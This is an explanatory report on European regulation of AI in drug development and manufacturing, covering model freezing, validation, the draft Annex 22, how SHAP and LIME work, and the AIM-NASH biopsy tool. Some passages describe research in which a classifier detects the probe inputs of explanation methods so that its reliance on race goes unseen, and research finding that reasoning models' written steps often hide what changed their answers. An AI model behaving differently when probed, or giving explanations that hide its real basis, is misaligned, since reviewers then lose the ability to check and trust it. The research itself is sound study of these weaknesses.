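Unlike the FDA, the EMA has no matrix for combining two ratings into one. It also treats the technology itself as a source of risk, along with the quality of the data, the context of use and the model's influence. Westman's list of risk factors includes the model's architecture. An EMA assessor could reasonably rate a neural network as riskier than a points score that does the same job, whereas the FDA would rate them alike.

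### Freezing a model in a pivotal trial

The EMA's strictest rules are for pivotal trials, the late-stage trials on which approval mainly depends. For example, a model might measure tumours on scans in a trial whose primary endpoint is tumour shrinkage. Before the trial relies on the model, the sponsor should test it on scans taken after its development ended, from patients or hospitals like those in the trial. The sponsor then describes the model and every step of data processing in the statistical analysis plan, which fixes the analysis before anyone sees the results.

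The EMA does not let a model keep adjusting its parameters as new cases arrive during the trial (incremental learning). A sponsor that wants to modify the model must go back to the regulator and amend the plan. The sponsor must freeze and document everything before closing the database and finding out who received the drug. If the sponsor makes an unplanned change after opening the data, the EMA treats the results as post hoc, so they cannot confirm that the drug works.

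Freezing the model stops a sponsor from trying several versions and choosing one that makes its drug look effective, whether the model is transparent or opaque. Suppose a drug does nothing and the sponsor can try 20 versions, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. If the versions were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Real versions of one model would give similar results, so the chance would be lower, but still above 5%.

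The EMA is less strict after approval. A company may let a model keep learning while it sorts reports of side effects, provided that the company validates and monitors the model. The freeze may apply again if the licence depends on a further study.

### More testing in exchange for less insight

The EMA wants models with high patient risk or high regulatory impact to be tested prospectively, on newly acquired data, particularly non-transparent models used in late-stage drug development. In Westman's summary, black boxes "require a more rigid validation/test protocol", whereas held-out past data may be enough for a low-risk use.

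The EMA asks for prospective tests because of data leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the model or its developers before the test. The agency accepts that nobody can rule this out completely. It lists overlapping databases, features shared by one sponsor's trial protocols, and general knowledge of how past trials turned out as possible sources. For example, a sponsor's earlier protocols might have required weekly blood tests for severely ill patients and monthly tests for everyone else. A model trained on those trials could learn to count the blood tests instead of using their results. It would do well on held-out patients from the same trials but badly in a new trial that tested everyone weekly.

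If the model were a points score, a reviewer would see the number of blood tests among its inputs and ask why it was there, but she probably wouldn't notice if a large network used that number when processing the raw records. A prospective test could expose the fault even if nobody understood it, but only if the new patients followed the new schedule. The test data therefore need to be new and to represent the future context of use.

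To this extent, validation can substitute for explanation. But it cannot do so completely, for the same reason as in the pneumonia case. If the hospitals changed their schedule again a year later, the test would not detect the change.

The EMA does not let a good explanation make up for weak validation. Even a fully interpretable model needs a prospective test if it affects the primary endpoint of a pivotal trial. A sponsor that chooses an interpretable model does not have to justify a black box or produce the explainability analyses, but it still has to collect new data for the test.

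Those data can take a long time to collect. The sponsor of Drug A needed about 740 participants to show that its model was safe enough. Recruiting all of them after finishing the model would take nearly 15 months at 50 a month. The EMA gives no formula for how much more testing an opaque model needs, so the sponsor would have to settle that with the agency too.

### Do fairness, accountability and bias justify the preference?

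The EMA gives three reasons for preferring transparent models: procedural fairness, accountability and the prevention of bias. It does not list reliability, although doubts about reliability are the obvious reason to test opaque models more heavily.

Of the three, bias best supports the preference for transparent models, because someone who can read a model may notice that it relies on an input that stands in for a patient's wealth or ethnicity. But a transparent model can be just as biased as an opaque one. If doctors had failed to record the reaction in some groups of patients, both models would learn from the wrong answers, and reading the points score would not reveal this. Reporting results separately for each group would help to find many biases in either type of model. The EMA already expects developers to examine whether their data are representative and how the model performs on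 minority classes.

Accountability depends less on the type of model, because the EMA holds sponsors and manufacturers responsible for every algorithm they use, including opaque ones. After a mistake, investigators would first need to establish provenance, meaning which version of the model was running and what data it had received. An explanation of the model's mechanism could then help them decide whether the model or the data caused the error.

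Procedural fairness usually means that people can understand and challenge decisions about them. This is somewhat relevant when a model is used to decide who goes home or receives a higher dose, but much less so when it measures tumours on anonymous scans. The EMA doesn't specify who is owed this fairness.

These reasons also don't justify the exception for black boxes well. If a participant is entitled to a decision she can understand, she doesn't obviously lose that entitlement because a points score performs poorly. One could answer that a wrong dose is unfair too, but that would justify the exception by accuracy rather than by her entitlement to understand.

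The rule makes more sense as a precaution against failures that tests miss. A readable model gives reviewers a second chance to find faults, which can be worth a small loss of accuracy as long as the model is good enough. If no readable model is good enough, the agency gives up that second chance and asks for more testing. This argument supports the rule as written, including the word "unsatisfactory", better than the three reasons do. But its strength depends on how well reviewers can find faults by reading a model, and the EMA cites no evidence that they can.

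### What the drug industry objects to

The drug industry's main objection is to the disclosure requirements. EFPIA (2024) argued that it would be disproportionate to make companies submit the architecture, logs and data that the EMA may request for some unqualified models. Like BIO in the US, it pointed out that sponsors may be unable to hand over what vendors keep secret. It also doubted that regulators need all this to judge a model, and feared that confidential material could become public through the EMA's disclosure policies. It accepted that sponsors might have to give a scientific rationale and "sufficient technical details" where a model affects a decision about benefits and risks.

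The worry about publication is a reasonable argument for keeping the files confidential, but the EMA could still inspect them. The objection about necessity deserves more attention, because reviewers need the development history partly to rule out leakage, and a properly run prospective test largely does that. EFPIA could fairly ask why a sponsor that has passed such a test must also hand over its training data. One answer is that the records would help reviewers judge where else the model might fail, but that matters less if the sponsor will use the model only once, in one trial.

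The EMA has a partial solution for vendors' models. Where patient risk or regulatory impact is high, it expects the vendor to have supplied the details by having the model qualified for the specific context of use. The vendor can then deal directly with the agency without revealing trade secrets to the sponsor. This could work for a company that sells one tool for reading liver biopsies, but the supplier of a general-purpose language model is unlikely to seek qualification for every use a drug company finds for it.

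EFPIA also wanted examples of how the EMA would assess risk in practice, so the two new labels had not settled the complaint about definitions.

In the 2025 case studies, one company asked regulators to put transparency ahead of explainability. Its model identified tissue structures and counted cell types on tumour slides from a completed phase 2 trial. Pathologists could compare its output with the slide, so the company saw little need for abstract explanations of how the network had produced it. That is a good argument for cell counts, but it would not work for a predicted risk of a reaction, which no expert can check by looking at the patient.

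The company used "transparency" to mean documentation and the possibility of an audit, which is provenance. If the EMA granted the request but applied its own glossary's definition, it would ask for something close to a full account of the mechanism, which the company was trying to avoid. Elsewhere in the same report, EFPIA asks regulators to agree on definitions of both words.

### The EMA and the FDA side by side

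| | EMA, reflection paper (2024) | FDA, draft guidance (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Prefers transparent models, and wants explainability methods for black boxes whenever possible | No preference; may call for "methodological transparency" about how developers built the model |
| Test data | A single final test on held-out data; newly acquired data where patient risk or regulatory impact is high, especially for opaque models | Data independent of development and similar to the context of use, with confidence intervals; prospective data are not on the list |
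| Provenance | Traceable record of data and processing; the agency may request architecture, logs and training data for high-risk or high-impact uses | Description of data, training and software control, with more detail as model risk increases |
| Model changes | No incremental learning in a pivotal trial; models frozen before unblinding; new evaluation after non-trivial software or hardware changes in high-risk, high-impact uses | Monitoring during use; the manufacturer decides in advance what triggers a new test, and reports changes that affect performance |
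| Third-party models | The vendor should have had the model qualified for the specific context of use where risk or impact is high | The sponsor describes any pre-trained model, its origin and its data |

A sponsor that planned to use the Drug A model in both regions would need the FDA's credibility plan and, for Europe, would also have to show that a points score was not good enough, attach explainability analyses and collect new test data. The FDA's draft would still be more helpful for deciding how much evidence the model's role calls for, because it includes a method for rating that role and two worked examples.

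### Ten principles, two mentions of explanation

In January 2026 the two agencies published a shared list of ten principles, the EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026). Eight of them contain neither the word "interpretability" nor "explainability". These eight cover human-centred design, a risk-based approach, compliance with standards, a clear context of use, expertise from several disciplines, data documentation, performance assessment, and managing the model throughout its life.

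Under Principle 7, which covers design and development, developers should follow best practice and use suitable data, "considering interpretability, explainability, and predictive performance". The principle does not specify which of these three qualities takes priority when they conflict. It also omits the EMA's preference for transparent models and the duty to show that a transparent model would be inadequate.

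Under Principle 10, users and patients should receive plain-language information about the model's context of use, performance, limitations, underlying data, updates, and "interpretability or explainability". On a literal reading, a company could comply by telling users that its model is a black box and naming the method that produces the explanations.

The wording on provenance and validation is firmer. Principle 6 calls for "detailed, traceable, and verifiable" documentation of data sources, processing steps and analytical decisions. Principle 8 calls for assessments of the complete system, including the people who use it, backed by validation of predictive performance. The principles the agencies agreed on therefore look much more like the FDA's draft than the EMA's black-box rule.

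The principles are not legally binding, but in *Life Sciences and Healthcare* the law firm Osborne Clarke expects them to increasingly influence what both agencies want from companies. They do not replace the reflection paper, so the EMA's preference still applies in Europe.

### Guidance in preparation, and the Biotech Act

The EMA put off many of the detailed requests it received in 2023 until it could write formal guidelines. Without waiting for them, companies discussed new uses of AI with European regulators in 2025, including predicting clinical outcomes, selecting patients and running simulated trials, according to the EMA's *2025 AI Observatory report* (2026).

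The guideline closest to the black-box rule will cover AI in clinical development. In June 2026 its drafters were still preparing a concept paper for public consultation and aimed to finish the guideline in 2027, according to the EMA's notes of a meeting with industry (2026). Guidance on monitoring the safety of marketed medicines will be written as questions and answers, with a consultation in spring 2027. Regulators and companies surveyed about its scope named human oversight as the most critical topic, according to early results in the EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a steering group meeting. The steering group expected a mature draft on computerised systems in clinical trials in late 2026 and the final rule on AI in medicine factories in early 2027.

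At the same meeting, the steering group approved a new body to keep these documents consistent with one another. The EMA and the FDA are also writing a shared glossary of about 50 terms, which they planned to publish in the last quarter of 2026. A common definition of "transparency" would reduce the confusion between the agencies and the industry.

Companies have asked for templates, checklists and examples of acceptable evidence. At a meeting in February 2026, regulators replied that very detailed rules may not be feasible because so much depends on context, according to notes published by the EMA (2026).

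The European Commission's December 2025 proposal for an EU Biotech Act would make this work a legal duty for the EMA. Article 31 would require the agency to publish guidance on AI across the whole life of a medicine and update it as appropriate. The EMA would need the agreement of the Commission, including its AI Office, and the guidance would have to be fully consistent with the AI Act. The agency would also have to publish guidance on using AI in the authorisation procedure. All of this guidance would be non-binding.

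Two further articles would support AI projects in health biotechnology. Article 32 covers trusted environments for testing new methods, which would have to share their results to inform EU guidance. Article 33 covers projects that prepare "provenance-verified datasets" for training and testing models. Articles 31 to 33 do not require anyone to be able to explain a model. Article 27e deals with AI in clinical trials.

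The EU's data protection authorities broadly supported the proposal in March 2026 but asked for clarifications, the law firm Alston & Bird reported. In June the European Parliament and the Council were still negotiating it, but the EMA had already decided to start on the guidance without waiting for them.

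## The draft EU rule for AI in medicine factories, and what feature attributions show

Europe's guidance on AI in medicine factories is further along than its guidance on AI in clinical development, and more specific about explanation. *Annex 22*, a six-page draft from July 2025, would add a chapter on AI to the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), the standard that inspectors apply to these factories. The EMA's inspectors wrote the draft with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), whose members include inspectorates well beyond the EU.

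The EMA's reflection paper recommends SHAP or LIME to help review black-box models. Under Annex 22, a manufacturer would have to review the results of such methods before approving a model's test, so it matters what the methods can show.

### Which models may make critical decisions

The draft covers machine-learning models in "critical" applications, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. The model must be static, so its parameters no longer change, and deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output. These conditions exclude models that keep learning on the production line, though the FDA's vial-inspection system could meet both. Under the draft, generative AI and large language models also "should not be used in critical GMP applications". For less critical work, such as drafting a training manual, a company may use a language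 model if qualified staff are responsible for checking its output.

The requirement for a static model is easy to understand, because test results apply only to the version tested. The requirement for determinism is harder to defend. *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) points out that drug makers have always controlled things that vary, such as potency tests on living cells. A company could also make a language model almost deterministic by having it choose the most probable next word every time.

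Drapeau explains that such a model would still have trouble meeting the draft's other requirements. The company could not prove that its test cases were absent from the training data, because it had never seen that data. The vendor might change the model without telling anyone, and the model can assign a high probability to the next word of a false sentence. I think these problems of provenance and validation are better reasons for the exclusion than variable output.

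For the models it permits, the draft mostly covers testing. A process expert approves the acceptance criteria beforehand, and the model must do at least as well as the process it replaces. Drapeau suspects that most companies have never measured the error rate of the process being replaced. The test data are kept in a repository that logs every access, and staff who have seen them should not train the model. The physical objects should also be new, so a vial photographed for training should not normally appear in the final test.

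### What the company must record, and who reviews it

The section on explainability has two clauses. Under the first, the system has to "capture and record the features in the test data" behind each decision, such as the rejection of a vial. Where applicable, the company should use feature attribution (such as SHAP or LIME) or visual tools such as heat maps. Under the second, "a review of these features should be part of the process for approval" of the test results, to ensure that the model relies on "relevant and appropriate features".

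The draft does not specify who the reviewer should be, although it makes a process expert responsible for the description of the intended use and for the acceptance criteria. A general clause requires the manufacturer (the "regulated user") to review the documentation even if a supplier built and tested the model. The manufacturer therefore remains responsible, but it could assign the review to a data scientist unfamiliar with filling lines or a quality manager unfamiliar with SHAP. The draft also has no criterion for rejecting a model because of the features it relies on, and it does not require anyone to check that the attributions accurately reflect how the model works.

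Two more clauses deal with confidence. The system should log the model's confidence score for each test case, where applicable. The company should set a threshold so that the model predicts only when suitable, and should consider having the model flag a case as "undecided" if the score is very low.

This helps only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that the model is right about 99% of the time when its score is 99%. If it gives that score to 10,000 vials but is right only 97% of the time, about 300 verdicts will be wrong instead of the expected 100, and none of those vials will be sent to a person as undecided. Neural networks are often overconfident, as Chuan Guo and colleagues found for image classifiers in 2017, but the draft does not mention calibration.

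A company may test a model less thoroughly if a human operator makes the decision with the model's advice. But it then has to monitor the operator's training and consistency as it would for any manual task, and for some processes a person may have to review every output. In the US, according to Drapeau, an FDA warning letter of April 2026 had a separate subsection on AI because a manufacturer had used AI-generated specifications and production records without adequate review by its quality unit.

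### The argument over generative AI

The consultation closed in October 2025 with about 1,300 comments, many about the exclusion of whole technologies. The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2025) asked the drafters to allow self-updating, probabilistic and generative models in critical uses if companies could justify them by a risk assessment. It also objected to dividing all uses into critical and non-critical, and recommended a graduated scheme like the FDA's. ISPE was right to criticize the definition, since the draft never explains what makes an impact "direct". Its line-by-line comments don't address the two clauses on explainability.

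The drafters had finished reviewing the comments by April 2026, according to *European GMP Regulations* (Paris, 2026), a report from an ISPE conference. The EMA then called a workshop for 30 June and 1 July. On the event page, *Good manufacturing practice*, the agency asked experts how the annex could accommodate adaptive and probabilistic models, whether guardrails could reliably catch fabricated data, and whether some critical decisions should stay off limits to AI whatever the safeguards. None of the questions mentions explainability, though transparency is among the workshop's objectives.

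According to EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026), the people leading the six topics all came from three industry associations, although the agency had also invited academics and other regulators. The second day was for the drafting group alone. Drapeau takes the workshop as a sign that the ban may soften. EMA has said only that it is still considering the results of the consultation.

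EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) schedules the final text of the annex to go to the European Commission by the end of 2026, which is consistent with the expected publication in early 2027. The annex was still a consultation draft on 4 November, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. As of December 2026, manufacturers therefore have only the 2025 draft to prepare from.

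### How SHAP divides the credit

SHAP comes from a 2017 paper by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who borrowed an idea from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley had worked out a way to divide the winnings of a team among its members. He imagined the members joining one at a time, noted how much each added on joining, and averaged over every possible order. SHAP treats the inputs as the team and the model's output as the winnings. The share of input *i* is

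φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every group *S* of inputs that does not contain *i*. The term *v(S)* is the output when the model has only the inputs in *S*. The fraction is the proportion of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

Suppose a version of the vial system has a scale as well as a camera, and scores how likely a vial is to be underfilled. Input A is a low liquid line in the image, and input B is a low weight. The table gives the scores of two models.

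| What the model has | Joint model | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sign | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| A, the low liquid line | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| B, the low weight | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Both signs | 0.60 | 0.60 |

With two inputs there are only two orders, so each gets a weight of one half. For the joint model:

φ_A = ½(0.30 − 0.10) + ½(0.60 − 0.20) = 0.30

φ_B = ½(0.20 − 0.10) + ½(0.60 − 0.30) = 0.20

The shares add up to 0.50, which is exactly the difference between the score with both signs and the score with neither. For the additive model:

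φ_A = ½(0.40 − 0.10) + ½(0.60 − 0.30) = 0.30

φ_B = ½(0.30 − 0.10) + ½(0.60 − 0.40) = 0.20

The two models have the same attributions but work differently. In the additive model, a low liquid line raises the score by 0.30 whatever the weight is. In the joint model, it raises the score by 0.20 by itself and by 0.40 if the weight is also low. The interaction is the part of the score that appears only when both signs are present. It is 0.60 − 0.30 − 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.20 in the joint model and zero in the additive one.

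Suppose the system rejects any vial that scores above 0.35, and the scale jams and shows a normal weight for every vial. An underfilled vial still has a low liquid line. The additive model scores it 0.40, so the system rejects it. The joint model scores it 0.30, so the system passes it and every other underfilled vial until someone repairs the scale. A reviewer under Annex 22 would have seen the same two sensible features with the same shares for both models, and had no reason to prefer either.

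A reviewer could distinguish the two models with an extension of SHAP that computes interactions separately. An ordinary SHAP attribution would also distinguish them for a vial with a low liquid line and a normal weight, where A's share is 0.20 in the joint model and 0.30 in the additive one. But the test data would have to contain such a vial, and then the test result alone would already show that the joint model lets it through.

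It is also unclear what it means for a model to lack an input. A network that expects a weight cannot run without one, so the usual software fills the gap with weights from other vials and averages the results. The software also has to sample from the possible groups of inputs, because 20 inputs make more than a million groups. Many of the combinations it creates would hardly ever occur on a production line, such as a low liquid line with a full vial's weight. In the example, these combinations alone determine how A and B divide the 0.50 between them.

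### LIME and saliency maps

LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, also feeds the model altered versions of one case. It fits its simple imitation, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, to the answers, and versions that resemble the original count for more. In symbols, it looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

Σ π(z) [ f(z) − g(z) ]² + Ω(g)

where *f* is the black box, *z* an altered case, π(*z*) its similarity to the original, and Ω(*g*) a penalty for complexity. The coefficients of *g* are the explanation.

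If LIME gave equal weight to all four rows of the table, it would find the same coefficients, 0.30 and 0.20, for both vial models. Its fit would be exact for the additive model but off by 0.05 on every row for the joint model. A reviewer who received only the coefficients would not see these errors, which are a clue that something is missing.

A saliency map is a heat map for an image. The simplest kind colours each pixel by how much the output would change if that pixel changed very slightly, which the software calculates from the network's gradient. Other kinds modify the gradient to get a cleaner picture, or use activity in a late layer of the network to find the regions that mattered. A bright patch on the liquid line shows that the network is sensitive there, but not whether it is measuring the height of the liquid or reacting to a reflection in the same place. To find that out, someone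 has to alter the image, or look inside the network with methods such as sparse autoencoders.

### Putting the explanations to the test

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether the maps depend on what a network has learned. They took trained image classifiers and replaced the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. A map that explains the network should change as its weights are replaced. Plain gradient maps did, and so did those from Grad-CAM, a popular method that uses the late layers. But maps from two other methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, stayed much the same. In another test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels, which left no real pattern to learn, and some of the maps still looked convincing.

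Some maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture without any training. This is a problem for Annex 22 because an outline of a vial includes the liquid line. A reviewer could approve a heat map for highlighting this relevant feature, even though the map would highlight the same feature for an untrained network.

Passing the check does not make a map trustworthy either. Alexander Binder and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that uninformative maps can score well on it. They also pointed out that randomising only the top layers leaves much of a network's activity intact, so even a good map need not change completely. The check is still easy to run, and a manufacturer could use it to rule out the worst methods before asking an expert to look at any heat maps.

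In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues exploited the artificial cases that both methods create. They built a classifier that rated criminal defendants by race alone, then added a detector for artificial cases. The classifier used race for real defendants and an irrelevant feature, invented by the researchers, for artificial ones. LIME identified the invented feature as the important one. SHAP was harder to fool, but it also often failed to rank race first.

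The vial example shows why this is possible. Suppose both models keep their scores of 0.10 for good vials and 0.60 for underfilled ones, and the supplier wants to remove B from the explanation. It only has to make the model return 0.60 for a low liquid line with a normal weight, and 0.10 for a normal line with a low weight. SHAP will then give A the full 0.50 and B nothing, whatever the model does with real vials. I don't expect many suppliers of factory cameras to cheat like this. The more ordinary worry is that a network's output is arbitrary for cases unlike those in its training data, which makes the attribution arbitrary too, without anybody intending it.

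The methods can also give conflicting results. Satyapriya Krishna, Tessa Han and colleagues compared six of them on tables, text and images in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). The methods often produced different sets of most important features, ranked features differently, and even conflicted on whether a feature raised or lowered the output. Most of the 25 data scientists they interviewed had met the problem at work, and tended to settle it by rules of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method. A manufacturer could run SHAP and LIME and file whichever result looked better. Annex 22 requires the company to approve a test plan with every step in advance, which offers some protection, but only if the plan names the attribution method.

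Better software would not remove all of these problems. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), by the statistician Blair Bilodeau and colleagues, examines methods that are complete and linear, as SHAP is. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the output and a baseline, as they did for the vials. It is linear if, when a model is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs. The paper proves that, for model classes as flexible as neural networks, someone using such attributions to infer how the model behaves near a given case may do no better than guessing.

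Suppose a model scores vials by volume alone, and gives 0.10 to a full vial of 10 ml and 0.60 to one of 9 ml. By completeness, the volume's share must be 0.50, the difference between the two scores. It would be the same whether the score at 8.9 ml rose to 0.65 or fell to 0.05, because the attribution compares 9 ml with 10 ml and does not measure how the score changes near 9 ml. A reviewer who wants to know what happens at 8.9 ml should run the model at that volume. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly advise deciding what you need to know and then querying the model directly.

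The theorem covers the worst case within a flexible class, so it does not prove that SHAP misleads about any particular camera. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025), Eric Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it narrows down the functions the model could be computing. SHAP explanations fail this test even for decision trees, if the trees can be any size. The researchers also derive conditions under which explanations become informative, but these are often stricter than one might expect. If they are right, the explanations the EMA requests for complex models are not a close substitute for the simple models it prefers.

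Generative models allow a different kind of explanation, because a user can ask them why they gave an answer. Drapeau warns that the reply is only more output and may not describe the computation behind the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025 with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the answer. The steps written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of these cases, and those written by DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. Both models are old now, but a model's explanation of why a batch was rejected would still need checking against other evidence, however fluent it was.

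### What a crude explanation can still catch

Attributions can still help a factory. Suppose the developers of the vial camera got most of their pictures of underfilled vials from one trial run, in which the vials carried an older label. The network might learn to treat that label as a sign of underfilling. It would then do very well on test vials from the same sources but badly in production. A process expert who saw a heat map that highlighted the label instead of the liquid would quickly become suspicious.

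She would not need to trust the map very far, because she could test what it suggests. Putting the old label on 50 correctly filled vials and running them past the camera would show whether the label drives the score.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried something similar when they introduced LIME. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which the wolves stood in snow, and showed its predictions to 27 graduate students. Ten of the 27 trusted the classifier at first, and three still did after seeing explanations that highlighted the snow. The number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25. Alex DeGrave and colleagues later found real faults of this kind in models for diagnosing COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The saliency maps sometimes highlighted text markers at the edge of the image, and the models did much worse on X-rays from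 other hospitals.

Snow and labels are easy to see, though. In 2022 Adebayo and colleagues trained models to rely on planted faults, then tested whether explanations would reveal those faults to a user who did not know what to look for. They mostly did not, particularly when the fault was subtle, such as a slight blur in the background. Some attributions also pointed to a planted fault that the model was not using. It is therefore worth testing a model whether its heat map looks suspicious or reassuring.

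Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, describes in Pharmaceutical Online how reviewers at a drug maker missed a fault of this kind. The company used an AI tool to rate deviations, the incidents in which a factory departs from its procedures, as low, medium or high risk. The quality team approved every rating, and each looked reasonable. Then Bhandari and the company compared several months of ratings by site and found that one packaging site never got a "high". The developers had trained the tool on a site that makes sterile products, and it rated an incident low or medium when it did not find words such as "sterile".

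LIME would probably have missed this fault. For text, it deletes words from the report and measures how the rating changes, so it cannot attribute a rating to the absence of a word. For the packaging site's reports, it would have highlighted other words, perhaps sensible ones. At the sterile site, it might have highlighted "sterile", which an expert would probably have accepted because contamination of a sterile product is dangerous. A comparison of outputs across sites, together with a record of where the training data came from, exposed the fault. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a new site.

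### Who is asking for the explanation?

The UK's medicines regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), took up the question of who needs which explanation at a workshop in March 2025. It concerned AI in medical devices, not the making of medicines, and the results are not formal policy. The participants came from the regulator, the health service, industry and universities. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* records a consensus that explanations should differ by audience:

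| Who | What they want from an explanation |
|---|---|
| Developers | To understand how the tool works and repair it when it goes wrong |
| Regulators | Proof that it is safe and works as it should, with the details behind its decisions |
| Clinicians | To see whether a suggestion fits accepted medical practice |
| Patients | A plain account of how a decision about their health came about |

Participants thought a global explanation, which describes a model's behaviour across all cases, would be more useful to regulators, and a local one, about a particular patient, more useful to clinicians. SHAP and LIME start from single cases, as do the records Annex 22 would require, so an inspector would have to combine many of them to see how the model behaves overall. Participants also warned against explaining too much, because an overload of information can lower a user's confidence and a little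 knowledge can make people overconfident.

The participants discussed OncoFlow, a tool that helps doctors choose cancer treatments. One of its models extracts facts from the patient's records and another matches them to treatments. Its developers used SHAP to chart how the wording of a clinical report affected what the tool extracted. Some participants doubted that such methods are reliable. They noted that SHAP and LIME rely on models that themselves need explaining, and that the factors a statistical method picks out may not match the way a doctor reasons. The MHRA had reached a similar view in earlier work, finding that explanation methods often add a layer on top of the black box without showing how it works.

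The participants suggested comparing several methods and checking whether the explanations seem plausible to clinicians. Both checks are sensible, but neither shows that an explanation describes the model correctly. LIME and SHAP can agree because they share a weakness, as Slack and colleagues demonstrated, and an edge detector can produce a plausible picture of a vial.

The same differences between users would arise in a factory, so it matters more who carries out the review in Annex 22. A process expert knows that the label has nothing to do with how much liquid is in the vial, while a data scientist knows how to check whether an untrained network would produce the same heat map. Under the current draft, either could approve the features without the other, and neither would have to test the model by putting the old label on a full vial.

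## AIM-NASH: what was asked of the first AI tool the EMA qualified

AIM-NASH, the first AI tool that the EMA qualified, is a neural network that scores liver biopsies in trials of drugs for a severe form of fatty liver disease. PathAI, a Boston company, makes the tool, which also gives its users coloured maps to inspect, in this case of liver tissue rather than vials. The EMA's committee for human medicines accepted it on 27 February 2025. The agency has published its reasoning, the questions its assessors asked when deciding whether drug trials could rely on the tool, and PathAI's answers.

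### Why one reading of a biopsy is not enough

MASH (metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis), formerly called NASH, is a disease in which fat builds up in the liver, the cells swell and become inflamed, and scar tissue forms. To measure this, a pathologist examines two stained slices of a biopsy and gives four scores.

| Feature | What the pathologist looks for | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | Fat in the liver cells | 0 to 3 |
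| Lobular inflammation | Clusters of inflammatory cells | 0 to 3 |
| Ballooning | Swollen, damaged liver cells | 0 to 2 |
| Fibrosis | Scar tissue | 0 to 4, where 4 is cirrhosis |

The first three add up to an activity score. A typical trial admits patients with a score of at least 4, including at least one point for each feature, and fibrosis of stage 2 or 3. One common measure of success is a drop of at least one fibrosis stage without a rise in the activity score. A difference of one point between two readings can therefore decide whether a patient enters the trial, and later whether the drug appears to have helped.

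Pathologists often disagree when they assess NASH histology. The European Medicines Agency's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) cites a study of 678 cases in which pathologists chose the same fibrosis stage only 51% of the time. Ballooning is especially hard to judge. In an example from PathAI's *Follow-up Qualification List of Issues Response* (2023), a group of experts marked about 100 possibly ballooned cells on one slide, but all agreed on only one.

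Trials often have two pathologists read each biopsy and a third settle disagreements. PathAI wants to replace that panel with software and one pathologist.

### Two networks with a map between them

AIM-NASH works in two stages. In the first, convolutional neural networks, a type suited to images, label every pixel of the scanned slide as fat, inflammation, ballooning, scar or some other kind of tissue. The labels form a coloured map, or overlay, that the pathologist can switch on and off while looking at the slide. PathAI trained the networks on 116,346 annotations by 76 pathologists.

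In the second stage, the software turns the map into a graph, a set of points with links between them, which represents the tissue features and their layout. Graph neural networks compute the four scores from it. Ten pathologists supplied the scores from which these networks learned. Some pathologists habitually score higher than others, so during training each of them had a personal correction:

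score given by pathologist *k* = unbiased estimate + bias of *k*

In use, the software drops the last term and reports the unbiased estimate.

The overlays that a pathologist inspects in AIM-NASH are therefore intermediate results of the computation itself. The second network works from the first network's map, so a ballooned cell that is missing from the map cannot be scored as ballooned. A SHAP chart or a saliency map, by contrast, comes from a separate calculation and may misrepresent a model that works well.

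The overlay still leaves both networks unexplained. It doesn't show why the first network classified a cell as ballooned, a kind of question that research on the internals of pathology models tries to answer. It also doesn't show how the second network weighs a thin band of scar against a thick one.

### How to read a weighted kappa

PathAI reported most of its results as weighted kappas. This measure compares the disagreement between two sets of scores with the disagreement that chance would produce:

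κ = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

PathAI used linear weights. If the tool and a panel both score a slide for ballooning, for example, a two-point difference between their scores counts twice as much as a one-point difference.

| | Tool: 0 | Tool: 1 | Tool: 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel: 0 | 19 | 6 | 0 | 25 |
| Panel: 1 | 6 | 38 | 6 | 50 |
| Panel: 2 | 0 | 6 | 19 | 25 |
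| Total | 25 | 50 | 25 | 100 |

The tool and the panel agree on 76 slides and differ by one point on 24, so the observed disagreement is 24 points. If the tool had assigned the same scores at random, it would have differed from the panel by an average of one point on each slide the panel scored 0 or 2, and half a point on each slide the panel scored 1. The expected disagreement is therefore 25 + 25 + 25 = 75 points, and kappa is 1 − 24/75, or 0.68.

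If eight of the 24 disagreements had been by two points and the totals had stayed the same, the tool would still have agreed with the panel on 76 slides, but kappa would have fallen to 0.57.

The EMA accepted a scale on which 0.4 to 0.6 means moderate agreement and 0.6 to 0.8 means strong agreement. It also accepted a non-inferiority margin of 0.1, half the width of one band. The tool passed if the 95% interval for its difference from the pathologists stayed above −0.1. In the example, a loss of 0.1 would mean seven or eight more one-point errors per 100 slides.

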